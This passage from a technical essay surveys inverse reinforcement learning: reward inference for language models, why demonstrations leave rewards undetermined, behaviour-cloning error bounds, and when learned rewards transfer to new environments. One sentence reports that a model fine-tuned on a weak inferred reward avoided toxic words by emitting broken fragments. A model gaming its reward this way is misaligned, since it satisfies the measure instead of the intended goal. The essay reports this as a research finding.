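Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. The dynamics are known and deterministic, and only the reward is missing. Exact planning is infeasible, however, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens.

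Most of this work therefore treats a whole reply as one action, so its Q-value is its reward and no planning is needed. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, inferred a linear reward in this way, using a language model's internal representation of the text as features. The demonstrator was also a language model, which they had trained to avoid toxic language using a classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. They compared its replies with those of the model before this training and fitted a Gaussian posterior over the weights under the Bradley–Terry model.

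The inferred reward ranked the trained model's reply higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the posterior mean reduced toxicity about as much as fine-tuning it on the classifier itself. With the posterior from only the first fifth of the data, though, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken fragments.

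This posterior is a rough approximation. It treats the weights as independent, which makes it too narrow when features overlap. If two weights have a true correlation of 0.9, for example, the fitted spread of each is only 44 per cent of the correct value. Bou and colleagues found a much narrower posterior after five successive updates than after a single fit, and interpreted this as progress in identifying the reward. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the data are divided, so if both runs used the same pairs, the difference came from the fitting procedure. Bou and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and a text's distance from the training data, which they took as evidence that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. In a linear model, however, the variance grows with the size of the features by construction. A better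 test used texts from prompts with planted, irrelevant keywords. The variance ranked such a text above a clean one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 58 per cent for a toxicity score.

Cai and colleagues kept the token-by-token process and applied AVRIL's objective to it, with a Gaussian for each reward but a single estimate of each Q-value. Their method has the same problem with uncertainty as AVRIL. Cai and Yuan later added the same objective to distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one, and scored summaries, translations and answers to arithmetic problems. Scores generally rose slightly, but this does not test the posterior.

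Other researchers apply Bayesian methods to reward models trained on human preferences. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameters, with a width set by the posterior's curvature there. For the three walks on the map, with a flat prior and β = 1, this approximation would give w = 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.61. The paper applies the approximation only to the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and treats the rest of the language model as fixed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a posterior over rewards from a few examples supplied when the model is in use.

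Many developers train an ensemble of reward models and treat the models' disagreement as uncertainty, without deriving it from a prior and a likelihood. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the accuracy and calibration of ensembles and Laplace approximations, and found that the size of the underlying language model and its initial training mattered most.

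## What unlimited demonstrations still leave undetermined

Better computation brings a learner closer to the exact posterior, but that posterior may stay wide however many demonstrations the learner sees. To find out how wide, suppose the learner has watched a person in one environment for so long that it knows the person's policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that counting actions is enough to learn the policy in the limit. If the person keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to each state on which they take a given action converges to the policy's probability for that action. The only remaining question is which rewards would produce that policy. The reward is identifiable if only one reward would produce it.

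### One free number per state

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the probabilities of two actions in the same state have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = β(Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)).

The policy therefore fixes the differences between Q-values within a state, but not their level. Write V(s) for the highest Q-value in state s. The person takes the best action most often, so every other Q-value lies below V(s) by an amount that the learner can read off the policy. Putting this into the Bellman equation solved for the reward, R = Q* − γE[V(s′)], gives

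R(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + (1/β)·log(π(a|s)/max π(a′|s)).

The policy determines the last term, but nothing determines V. We can choose any number for each state, and the formula gives a reward that fits the policy. Under that reward, the chosen numbers satisfy the Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so these numbers are the true values of the states. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the formula gives every reward that fits the policy and no others.

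Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n·k rewards to infer. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is n fewer than needed. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the learner must infer 400 rewards from 300 independent numbers.

On the two-route map, suppose that each of the ten steps has its own reward. A walker with w = 2 and β = 1 takes the dry route 88 per cent of the time. From this, the learner can work out that the dry route is worth 2 points more, but that is only one constraint on ten rewards. The true rewards along the muddy path are −1, −3, −3 and −1, but −1, −3, −8 and +4 have the same total and fit just as well. A reward of −8 for turning onto the muddy path and 0 for each later step on it also fits equally well.

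The maximum causal entropy model also leaves one number per state free. Its version of the formula has log π(a|s) in place of the last logarithm, so the same policy leads to a different but equally large family of rewards.

A perfect chooser's demonstrations leave much more undetermined, because only mistakes reveal the size of the gaps in reward between options. Even an imperfect chooser may rarely make mistakes. With w = 2, a walk by someone with β = 5 carries about 1/90 as much information about w as a walk by someone with β = 1, because the person with β = 5 almost never takes the muddy route.

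Cao and colleagues also describe an exception, when the person faces a known deadline and the rewards don't change over time. With one move left, only the reward of that move and the known reward at the end matter. With two moves left, the reward of the following move also matters. Comparing behaviour at different times can therefore separate immediate rewards from later ones. If the person follows the maximum causal entropy model and their moves always succeed, this comparison can determine the reward up to a constant. It does so when they can stay put at the start, can reach every state within d moves, and have at least d + 1 moves before the deadline.

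### Shaping, redistribution and scale

Two rewards that fit the same policy can differ by potential shaping, which assigns every state s a number u(s), called its potential, and adds γu(s′) − u(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, arriving at a state adds its potential and leaving subtracts it again. Only −u of the starting state is left, and the person cannot change where they start. The strange rewards of −8 and +4 on the muddy path come from a potential of −5 on the last cell before home and 0 everywhere else.

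The same principle holds with discounting, but the amounts change. Suppose someone alternates between days at home and days at the office, regardless of what they do in either place, and γ = 0.9. If we raise the reward of every home day by 9 and lower that of every office day by 10, their choices stay the same, because 10 points tomorrow are worth 9 today. Cao and colleagues use a general version of this example.

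Giving every state the same potential adds a constant to every reward, which makes no difference in a task that never ends. But the walk on the map ends at home, so home must have a potential of 0. Adding 1 to the reward of every step on the map would favour the longer route by 2 points.

Rewards may also depend on where an action leads. On icy ground, a step might reach the intended dry cell 90 per cent of the time, for a reward of −1, and slide into mud otherwise, for a reward of −3. The average is −1.2. A walker who gets 0 for the dry cell and −12 for the slide has the same average and will behave identically, despite minding the mud far more. Skalse and Abate call such a change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. It also covers moves that never happen, such as jumping from the fork straight to the front door, whose reward could take any value. Cao and colleagues don't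 count this freedom because they treat the average reward of each action as the unknown.

Skalse and Abate prove that when β and γ are known, shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity of the Boltzmann-rational model. They also prove that neither one changes which of two policies is better in the environment where the learner watched the person. A learner that stays in that environment can therefore use any reward that fits the demonstrations, but this guarantee no longer holds once the dynamics change.

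If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is undetermined as well, because the factor 1/β in the formula is also unknown. This is also harmless in the original environment. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, and that no other error in the choice model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

Some states never appear in the demonstrations because the person cannot reach them. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries every action, so they visit every reachable state. But if a wall closes off a garden, they would behave the same way whether the garden was worth −100 or +100 to them, so the demonstrations can't reveal its value.

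The derivation also assumes that no constraint limits the person's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two options worth 0 and 2. At β = 1, an unconstrained person takes the better option 88 per cent of the time. If a rule caps this rate at 75 per cent, the person takes it as often as the cap allows. A learner that doesn't account for the cap then infers a reward gap of 1.1 instead of 2, and accounting for it establishes only that the gap is at least 1.1.

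### What a short list of features changes

Most of these alternative rewards depend on particular cells. A bonus of 4 for the last step home cannot be written as a fixed penalty per step plus a fixed penalty per mud cell, so a learner restricted to rewards of the form w·φ cannot infer it. Restricting the reward to a few features can remove all the ambiguity.

To find the condition, suppose that two lists of weights, w and w′, both fit the policy. Their rewards can then differ only by a shaping term, so for some choice of V

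(w′ − w)·φ(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] in every state and for every action.

If we add up the right-hand side along a path, everything cancels except V of the starting state, so the combination of features on the left has the same expected discounted total whatever the person does. The converse also holds, so for a known β, the weights are identifiable exactly when the person can influence the expected total of every combination of the features.

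Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into a test that a computer can run before anyone records a demonstration. Let F be a matrix with one column per feature and one row per pair of state and action, and let E − γP be the matrix whose columns generate all the shaping terms. If

rank[F, E − γP] = rank F + rank(E − γP),

the two sets of columns have only zero in common, and the policy determines the reward. It also determines the weights, provided that no feature is a combination of the others. They prove this for demonstrators who value randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model, but the shaping terms are the same for the softmax over Q*. With independent features, the test can succeed only if there are at most n(k − 1) of them. The grid with 100 cells and four actions has room for 300, far more than most designers would use.

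Even with few features, demonstrations can leave the weights undetermined, as the two-route map shows. Let a again be the weight of a step and b the weight of a mud cell. Steps and mud cells together total 6 on both routes (4 + 2 and 6 + 0), so adding the same number to a and b does not change the choice probabilities. The log odds of a dry walk are 2β(a − b), so if the true weights are −1 and −2 and β = 1, the learner can infer only that a − b = 1. Weights of 0 and −1 fit equally well, and so do +5 and +4, which describe a walker who enjoys mud. The earlier examples could recover w only because they fixed the penalty for each step at 1.

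Adding the pointless dry loop of 8 steps separates the two features. The loop differs from the short dry route only in its two extra steps, so the ratio of the two routes' probabilities determines a, and the muddy route's probability then determines b. If β is unknown, the learner still gets the ratio b/a, which is the penalty for a mud cell measured in steps.

Other weights stay undetermined on any map. A walker may hate rain, but no route changes the weather, so the weight on rain could be anything. The weight on "mud cell in the rain" can affect the route, because the walker can avoid mud on wet days. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an unrestricted reward cannot be identified when some variables evolve the same way whatever the demonstrator does, even with many demonstrators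 in different environments. They treat separately the case in which some combination of features is constant, such as a feature that counts every step. In a task that never ends, the reward is then identifiable at best up to a constant.

A designer can instead assume that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. As Rolland and colleagues recount, a single demonstrator's behavior then determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the actions lead to sufficiently different states. This condition fails for the person who alternates between home and office, because no action changes where they will be tomorrow.

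Many features fall between those the person controls freely and those outside their control, in that they almost always vary together. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the curvature of the learner's loss, which is how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move in a given direction. If the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations helps. If it is small but positive, the weights are identifiable, but estimating them may take an impractical number of demonstrations. The rank test doesn't distinguish a small positive curvature from a large one.

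### Where the posterior keeps the prior's shape

Every pair of weights on the line a − b = 1 gives the recorded walks the same probability. Bayesian updating therefore multiplies the prior by the same number at every point on the line, so the posterior keeps the prior's shape along it, however many walks are recorded.

Suppose the learner starts with independent Gaussian priors for the step weight a and the mud-cell weight b, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited walks on the two-route map establish that a − b = 1. The posterior means are then 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, and both standard deviations remain at 0.71. The learner therefore estimates that the walker enjoys each step, although the true value of a is −1. With a prior standard deviation of 3 for b, the means would be 0.1 and −0.9. The prior determines how the known difference is split between the two weights, however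 much data the learner receives.

The mistake is harmless on this map, because every set of weights on the line favors the dry route by 2 points. It matters more if a reader takes the posterior means as a description of the walker. Villin and colleagues project out of the loss the directions that a given environment cannot reveal, rather than using a prior to fill the gap. This keeps random variation in the demonstrations from pushing the estimate along those directions.

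### Which policies a uniform prior favours

Lazzati and Metelli show that the uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 is not neutral between policies. This matters if the prior has a permanent influence, because a neutral prior then seems the safest choice.

One of their examples amounts to two rooms. In the first, a person can stay or move to the second, which has two activities and no way back. The person chooses perfectly, and γ is close to 1, so only the long run matters. There are four possible policies, and a prior that was neutral between them would give each a probability of 1/4. A uniform prior over rewards gives only 1/6 to the policy of staying in the first room and, if ever in the second, preferring the first activity there. That policy is optimal only when staying has a higher reward than the first activity and the first activity has a higher reward than the second, and three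 independent draws fall into that order one time in six. Staying is best only a third of the time, because its one reward has to beat the rewards of both activities, so a uniform prior over rewards favours places with more to do.

Ramachandran and Amir gave rewards to states, not actions, but the problem remains. If a person can stay in either of two rooms or switch, and each room has one reward, switching every time is optimal only when the rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero under the uniform prior.

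When a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes a single choice between two actions, even odds require equal rewards, while odds of two to one require rewards that differ by log 2, or about 0.69. Among pairs of rewards between −1 and 1, the line of equal pairs is about 1.5 times as long as the line of pairs with that difference, so the prior puts more weight on indifference than on two-to-one odds.

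The objection matters less where the features make the weights identifiable, because enough data then overcomes any prior that does not rule out the true weights. It is strongest when every state and action has its own reward, the case Lazzati and Metelli study.

They propose to limit the values of the states, and the gaps between the best action and the others, instead of limiting the rewards. Each policy within those limits then has an equally large set of rewards that fit it. The learner uses the average of that set, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. By the same linearity argument that supports planning with the posterior mean, the best policy for the centroid has the lowest average loss over the set. The average is also easy to compute. Each V(s) is as likely to be positive as negative, so the shaping terms average to zero, and what remains, after rescaling, is

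R(s,a) = log(π(a|s)/max π(a′|s)).

The most frequent action in each state gets a reward of 0 and the others get less. A program can estimate these rewards by counting actions, without planning, sampling or knowing the dynamics. The number of demonstrations it needs for a given accuracy scales inversely with the probability of the rarest action. In the original environment, planning with the centroid produces a policy that is also optimal for the true reward.

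On the map, the centroid gives a reward of 0 for turning onto the dry path, −2 for turning onto the muddy one and 0 for every later step. This reward reproduces the choice at the fork but has no term for mud. A learner with features for steps and mud could not represent it, because a reward of 0 for every later step would require both weights to be 0. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, planning with the centroid mostly repeats the actions the demonstrator took most often.

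Their prior is also neutral only under one way of measuring policies, because it is uniform over the logarithms of the probability ratios rather than over the probabilities themselves. For a single choice between two actions, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the gap limited to 10 points, about 78 per cent of the prior falls on people who take one of the actions more than nine times out of ten. Ten points is the smallest limit for which Lazzati and Metelli guarantee that the set covers all rewards between −1 and 1. They use the prior to choose one reward when nothing else is known, and do not present it as a belief about real demonstrators. They also note that a prior designed to be neutral in one environment may not be neutral in another.

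## Why a reward can carry over where a copied policy cannot

People who say that a reward generalises better than a copied policy may mean that a learner with a reward performs better in states of the same task that the demonstrations never covered. They may also mean that it performs better when the task changes, because the map is new or actions have different effects. These claims rest on different arguments, and the first has lost some of its support since 2024.

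### How a clone's mistakes add up

Behaviour cloning trains only on states the person visited. After one mistake, the copied policy may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is little better than a guess.

Suppose a clone has to follow a hillside path for T = 100 steps and loses 1 point for every step it spends off the path. While it is on the path, it picks a wrong action with probability ε = 0.01. If it never finds its way back, a first mistake at step t loses it T − t + 1 points. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up these losses, each multiplied by its probability:

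Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)·(T − t + 1).

For the hillside path, the sum is about 37 points. With ε = 0.001, the sum is 4.9 points for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the loss.

The same reasoning gives a simpler bound. The chance of making any mistake in T steps is at most Tε, and a mistake loses at most T points, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) established this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. For the hillside path, the bound is 100 points, the most the clone could lose. Actual losses can come within a constant factor of the bound. In one sequence-prediction example, an error rate of 1 per cent leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

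The loss grows more slowly if the person can correct the clone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger. The clone acts, the person labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there, and the clone retrains on all the labels collected so far. These rounds repeat until the clone has trained on the states its own mistakes lead to.

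The new bound comes from supposing that the clone acts for the first t steps and the person then takes over. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the two disagree at that step. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can lose when the person takes over immediately afterwards. Adding these losses over all T steps gives an expected loss of at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the clone itself reaches.

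If a wrong step off the hillside path loses the person 1 point before they return to it, then u = 1 and the bound is Tε, or 1 point instead of 100. If the path runs along a cliff, u is close to T and correction barely lowers the bound. DAgger also needs a person willing to label states. In their review of models of how people travel, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that recorded travel data rarely allow this.

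A learner that has inferred a reward can work out the corrections itself. If it knows how much the person dislikes being off the path and has a map of the hillside, it can plan a way back from any point, even one nobody has visited. This is the usual argument for expecting it to do better than a copied policy in unfamiliar states.

### When cloning has no such penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a clone's loss often does not grow with T² at all. They assume that the person always takes the same action in the same state, and that the clone chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the person's. Training minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded actions, which is the usual objective. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone then loses at most

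8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

after n demonstrations, where R is the largest possible total reward. The length T matters only if it increases R or the number of policies.

The proof is based on whole walks rather than single steps. A walk is bad if the clone and the person would disagree anywhere along it. They behave identically until their first disagreement, so the share of bad walks is the same whether the clone or the person is walking. The clone loses at most R on a bad walk. A policy with 10 per cent bad walks will match 100 demonstrations with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Even if Π contains 1,000 such policies, the chance that any of them matches is below 3 per cent. After 100 demonstrations the clone will therefore almost certainly lose less than a tenth of R on average, however long the walks are.

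The older bound is correct, but it treats ε as fixed. When mistakes are spread evenly over all walks, each demonstration provides T chances to catch them, so ε falls as T rises. Mistakes that occur only in a rare kind of walk are harder to catch, but they affect only those few walks.

Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, with tasks of 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled to keep the expert's total constant. In these tests, they made the expert always choose the same action in the same state. Longer tasks did not make the clones noticeably worse. Losses rose with length in a bracket-closing task, however, and slightly in a driving game. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and the size of the expert networks' weights supports that explanation.

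The result also depends on the clone using one rule for every step, or at least sharing parameters between steps. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with T and the quadratic growth returns. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can question the person while it practises.

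A Boltzmann-rational person chooses partly at random, so the assumption of consistent choices fails. Foster and colleagues show that with n demonstrations, the clone's loss then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. If each of T steps can earn up to 1 point, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² in the worst case. It grows only with T if no single action changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount. Letting the person correct the clone does not improve the worst case here either, so the difficulty comes from the randomness of the choices and not from the clone drifting away from the demonstrated situations.

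These results concern a clone that aims to match the person, slips included, whereas *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies one that has to match what the person would achieve without slips. In its model, the demonstrator's action at each step has probability η of being drawn from a noise distribution. The number of demonstrations the clone needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2). For T = 100, this factor is 2.8 when η is 0.01 and about 46,000 when η is 0.1. If the learner can query the noisy demonstrator in the states it reaches, the number it needs grows only with T².

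This is a reason to model a person's mistakes, as Bayesian reward learning does, though the figures do not apply directly to Boltzmann-rational people, who make worse mistakes less often. A clone can also avoid many of the person's mistakes by always taking the action they took most often in each state. A clone of the walker who went around the mud nine times out of ten would then always go around it. This method fails in states that the demonstrations rarely reach.

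Compounding errors remain a problem when the clone cannot represent the person's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studies learners that see only part of the situation, found that cloning errors grew strongly with the length of the task. It suggests that the mismatch between the person's policy and what the clone can represent may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of demonstrations. In the earlier example, the person avoids an obstacle that the robot cannot detect, and more demonstrations of the same kind do not remove that mismatch.

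Continuous actions, such as steering angles, also lead to errors because the clone never reproduces them exactly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that changing the learning procedure alone cannot rule out exponential error growth in this setting. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of a clone that uses only the current state can grow as 2^T over T steps. If the clone instead commits to k actions at a time and predicts all of them well, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k). For 20 steps, that reduces the factor from about a million to 1,296 with k = 5 and to 121 with k = 10. A clone that chooses single actions from an earlier state gets the same improvement, so much of the benefit seems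 to come from the clone not reacting to its latest error.

### The value of knowing the dynamics

Comparisons between cloning and reward learning are often unequal because only the reward learner is given the dynamics. Sun and van der Schaar note that inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes access to the dynamics, which lets the learner try out any number of courses of action. Without it, the learner cannot find out what happens after actions missing from the demonstrations. For example, a learner that has strayed from the hillside path and has no map may have learned how much the person wants to be back on it, but it cannot work out which way to go.

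Knowing the dynamics helps even if the learner never infers a reward. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for learning from a person who always takes the same action in a given state. It copies the person in states the demonstrations cover. In other states, it uses the dynamics to choose actions that make its overall pattern of visited states resemble the person's. In the setting where ordinary cloning loses an amount proportional to T² over T steps, this algorithm loses at most an amount proportional to T^1.5. Ignoring constants, that is ten times less at T = 100.

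Adversarial imitation also uses a simulator. It compares how often the learner and the person take each action in each state over complete trajectories. Tran and colleagues say that this can reduce compounding errors, but that matching current behaviour does not recover preferences that stay stable when conditions change. A fair test of how much the reward itself helps in unfamiliar states would compare reward learning with a method like this, which Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment did not do.

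### The same walker on new maps

The case for rewards looks stronger when the task changes. Lazzati and Metelli mention a typical example, in which a robot learns from demonstrations in a simulator and then has to act in the real world. For the walker, the new task can be a different map, where it still loses 1 point for each step and w points for each mud cell.

| Map | Muddy route | Dry route | Muddy route better if | Best for w = 2 | Best for w = 3 |
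|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 steps, 2 mud cells | 6 steps | w < 1 | dry | dry |
| Shortcut | 3 steps, 1 mud cell | 8 steps | w < 5 | muddy | muddy |
| Detour | 4 steps, 2 mud cells | 9 steps | w < 2.5 | muddy | dry |

A walker with w = 2 and β = 1 takes the dry route on the old map 88 per cent of the time. On the shortcut map, the same walker would take it only 5 per cent of the time, for an average total of −5.1. A clone that learned to turn onto the dry path still does so 88 per cent of the time on the shortcut map, and averages −7.6. A learner that has narrowed w to between 0 and 3 takes the muddy route and gets −5. A more precise estimate of w would not change its route, because every value below 5 leads to the same choice.

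The general argument behind this example has four premises:

1. The person's reward stays the same from one task to the next.
2. The demonstrations reveal the parts of the reward that matter in the new task.
3. The learner knows the new dynamics and can plan in them.
4. A cloned policy already mixes the reward with the old dynamics.

The fork shows this mixing. On the old map, the log odds of a dry walk are β(2w − 2), because the muddy route has two mud cells and the dry route has two extra steps. For this walker, that equals 2. On the shortcut map, the log odds are β(w − 5), which equals −3. The clone has learned only the 2, and nobody can calculate the −3 from that without knowing how many steps and mud cells produced the 2.

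Copied behaviour can still work on a new map. If the only change is a third mud cell on the old muddy route, the dry route remains best for w = 2, and the clone takes it without planning.

A designer can also give the clone features of each action as input. One class of policies that Foster and colleagues analyse gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a list of the action's features and θ is a list of learned weights. If φ counts the steps and mud cells on each route, this is the Boltzmann-rational formula with θ = βw, where w is the list of reward weights. A clone trained this way on several suitable maps would also choose correctly on the shortcut map, because it has in effect learned the reward. But someone has to calculate the route totals from each map. If there are further choices after the fork, the totals also depend on what the walker will do later,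 so the clone would have to learn how to plan.

### When the preference or the map is wrong

The walker's reward may change. Suppose the recorded walks all took place on Sundays, when a step lost 1 point and a mud cell lost 2. On Monday the walker is late for work, and each step loses 3. Even on the old map, the muddy route is now better, at −16 points compared with −18 for the dry route. The reward learner still goes around the mud, and the clone usually does too. A feature for "step taken while late" could represent the difference, but the Sunday walks contain no evidence about its weight.

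A learned reward may also describe something other than a preference. Tran and colleagues discuss a commuter who drives around a toll road. The commuter may dislike the toll, have to meet a school deadline, lack a suitable vehicle, not know about the road or be avoiding traffic. The GPS record may also have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit the detour under any of these explanations. If the reason was traffic, the learner will keep avoiding the road after the traffic has gone. They conclude that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than conditions specific to one city or errors in the data.

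A correct reward can still lead to a bad plan if the learner is wrong about the new dynamics. Suppose rain has turned the other two cells of the shortcut's muddy route into mud, but the learner still has yesterday's map. For w = 2, the muddy route is now worth −9 and the dry route −8. The learner takes the muddy route, while a clone that always repeats the dry turn happens to take the better one.

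The plans themselves can also change the dynamics. When a road closes, a model of a single driver may correctly find the fastest detour, but the detour becomes slow if thousands of drivers take it. Tran and colleagues point out that predicting the result then requires both each traveller's reward and a model of how travellers affect one another.

### When the old walks do not settle the new choice

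Demonstrations on the old map may not give enough information about the weights that matter on the new one. Suppose the walker has w = 2 and takes the dry route ten times in a row, which happens 28 per cent of the time at β = 1. These walks make small values of w unlikely but do not rule out large ones. With a uniform prior between 0 and 10, the learner's posterior mean for w is about 6.2. On the shortcut map, this learner values the muddy route at −9.2 and takes the dry one, just as the clone does. If one of the ten walks had been muddy, the mean would have been about 2.4, and the learner would have chosen correctly.

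The detour map requires a more precise estimate of w, because the better route changes at a value between 2 and 3. When the walker with w = 3 went around the mud nine times and through it once, the learner's mean for w was 2.26, given β = 1 and a uniform prior over 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learner therefore values the muddy route at about −8.5 and takes it, although its true value is −10 and the dry route is worth −9. A clone that copies the nine-to-one ratio averages −9.1, so copying does better here than inferring the reward.

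More walks on the old map would eventually correct the mistake, but slowly, because walkers with w = 2 and w = 3 both nearly always go around the mud there. If w is 3, it takes about 41 walks on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 3 over 2. On the detour map, the two kinds of walker usually make opposite choices, so about 7 walks are enough.

If the learner does not know the penalty for a step, more walks on the old map do not help. In the previous section, such a learner saw unlimited walks by someone with w = 2 and still estimated the weights at 0.5 per step and −0.5 per mud cell. Under these weights, the muddy route on the shortcut map is worth 1 and the dry route is worth 4. The learner takes the longer, dry route because its estimate gives a positive reward for each step, and it loses 3 points.

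Lazzati and Metelli group existing methods by what they do when several rewards fit the demonstrations but lead to different behaviour in the new task. Some plan with any one reward that fits, which works only if that reward happens to be close to the true one. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious. Still others average the rewards that fit, as planning with the posterior mean does. Lazzati and Metelli's own average, the reward centroid, penalises only the turn onto the muddy path, so a learner that uses it unchanged on the shortcut map will keep to the dry route as well.

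## When learned rewards transfer: theorems and experiments

A learner can go wrong on a new map because several rewards fit the old walks equally well but recommend different routes. Skalse and Abate proved how far apart these rewards can be when nothing restricts them. They compare two rewards by how each ranks the available policies, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, by any amount, the rewards that fit the observed policy span the whole scale in the new environment, whichever policy that was. The same is true if only the discount factor γ changes, unless the person's actions have no influence on where they go next. Both results hold for perfect choosers, Boltzmann-rational people and the maximum causal entropy model, even with unlimited demonstrations.

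### How a small change can reverse a learned preference

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, or diagonally up or down to the right, each a third of the time, and the other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 point for each of the three rightward landings and −1 for each leftward one. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and +2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 point for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so they lead to identical behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

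The dynamics change a great deal in that example. A small change can do the same damage only if the rewards are large and almost cancel out on average. In the earlier example of icy ground, a step had a 90 per cent chance of reaching a dry cell, which earned −1, and a 10 per cent chance of sliding into mud, which earned −3, so the average reward was −1.2. Rewards of +98.8 and −901.2 have the same average. If the chance of sliding rises to 11 per cent, the average falls only to −1.22 under the true rewards, but to −11.2 under the alternative ones. If the change in probability were one-tenth as large, the two alternative rewards would have to be about ten times further apart to have the same effect.

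Changes in the discount factor work in a similar way. With γ = 0.9, adding 450 points to one step and subtracting 500 from the next leaves their combined value unchanged, because 500 points one step later are worth 450 now. With γ = 0.91, the later loss counts as 455, so the two changes together lower the value by 5 points.

These worst-case theorems show that no guarantee can cover every reward that fits, but a real learner would be unlikely to choose +98.8 and −901.2. A designer can also exclude such rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on where the action leads, no two candidates can differ by redistribution alone. If only a single transition carries any reward, no two candidates can differ by potential shaping either. These restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them and the learner returns only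 rewards that do. A prior can provide similar but weaker protection. If the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of being simple, and the learner always prefers simple rewards, a guarantee that covers simple rewards holds at least 95 per cent of the time.

The problem remains even when the reward depends only on state and action. Suppose the walker has w = 2 and the learner can assign each step its own reward. Along the muddy path, rewards of −1, −3, +2 and −6 fit the old walks as well as the true rewards of −1, −3, −3 and −1, because both lists add up to −8. Now suppose a fallen tree diverts the end of the dry path onto the last cell of the muddy one. The dry route takes 7 steps and is worth −7, which is still better than −8. But a learner with the alternative rewards gives the six old steps −6 and the last step another −6, so it values the dry route at −12 and walks through the mud. A learner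 restricted to one penalty per step and one per mud cell could not have inferred those rewards.

### Watching the person in two environments

Observing the same person in a second environment can resolve ambiguity that no amount of data from the first could resolve. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) found conditions under which two environments determine even an unrestricted reward over states and actions, up to a constant. They worked with the maximum causal entropy model, but the same argument applies to the softmax over Q*.

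In one environment, the policy determines the reward except for one free number V(s) per state. In a second environment there is another free number per state, but the reward is the same. Writing L for the part of the formula that the learner can read off the policy, and using subscripts for the two environments, we get

V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)] + L₁(s,a) = V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s′)] + L₂(s,a)

for every state and action. On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. Adding the same constant to every V₁ and V₂ never breaks an equation, so the reward is at best determined up to a constant. If the equations rule out every other change, the learner has found the reward.

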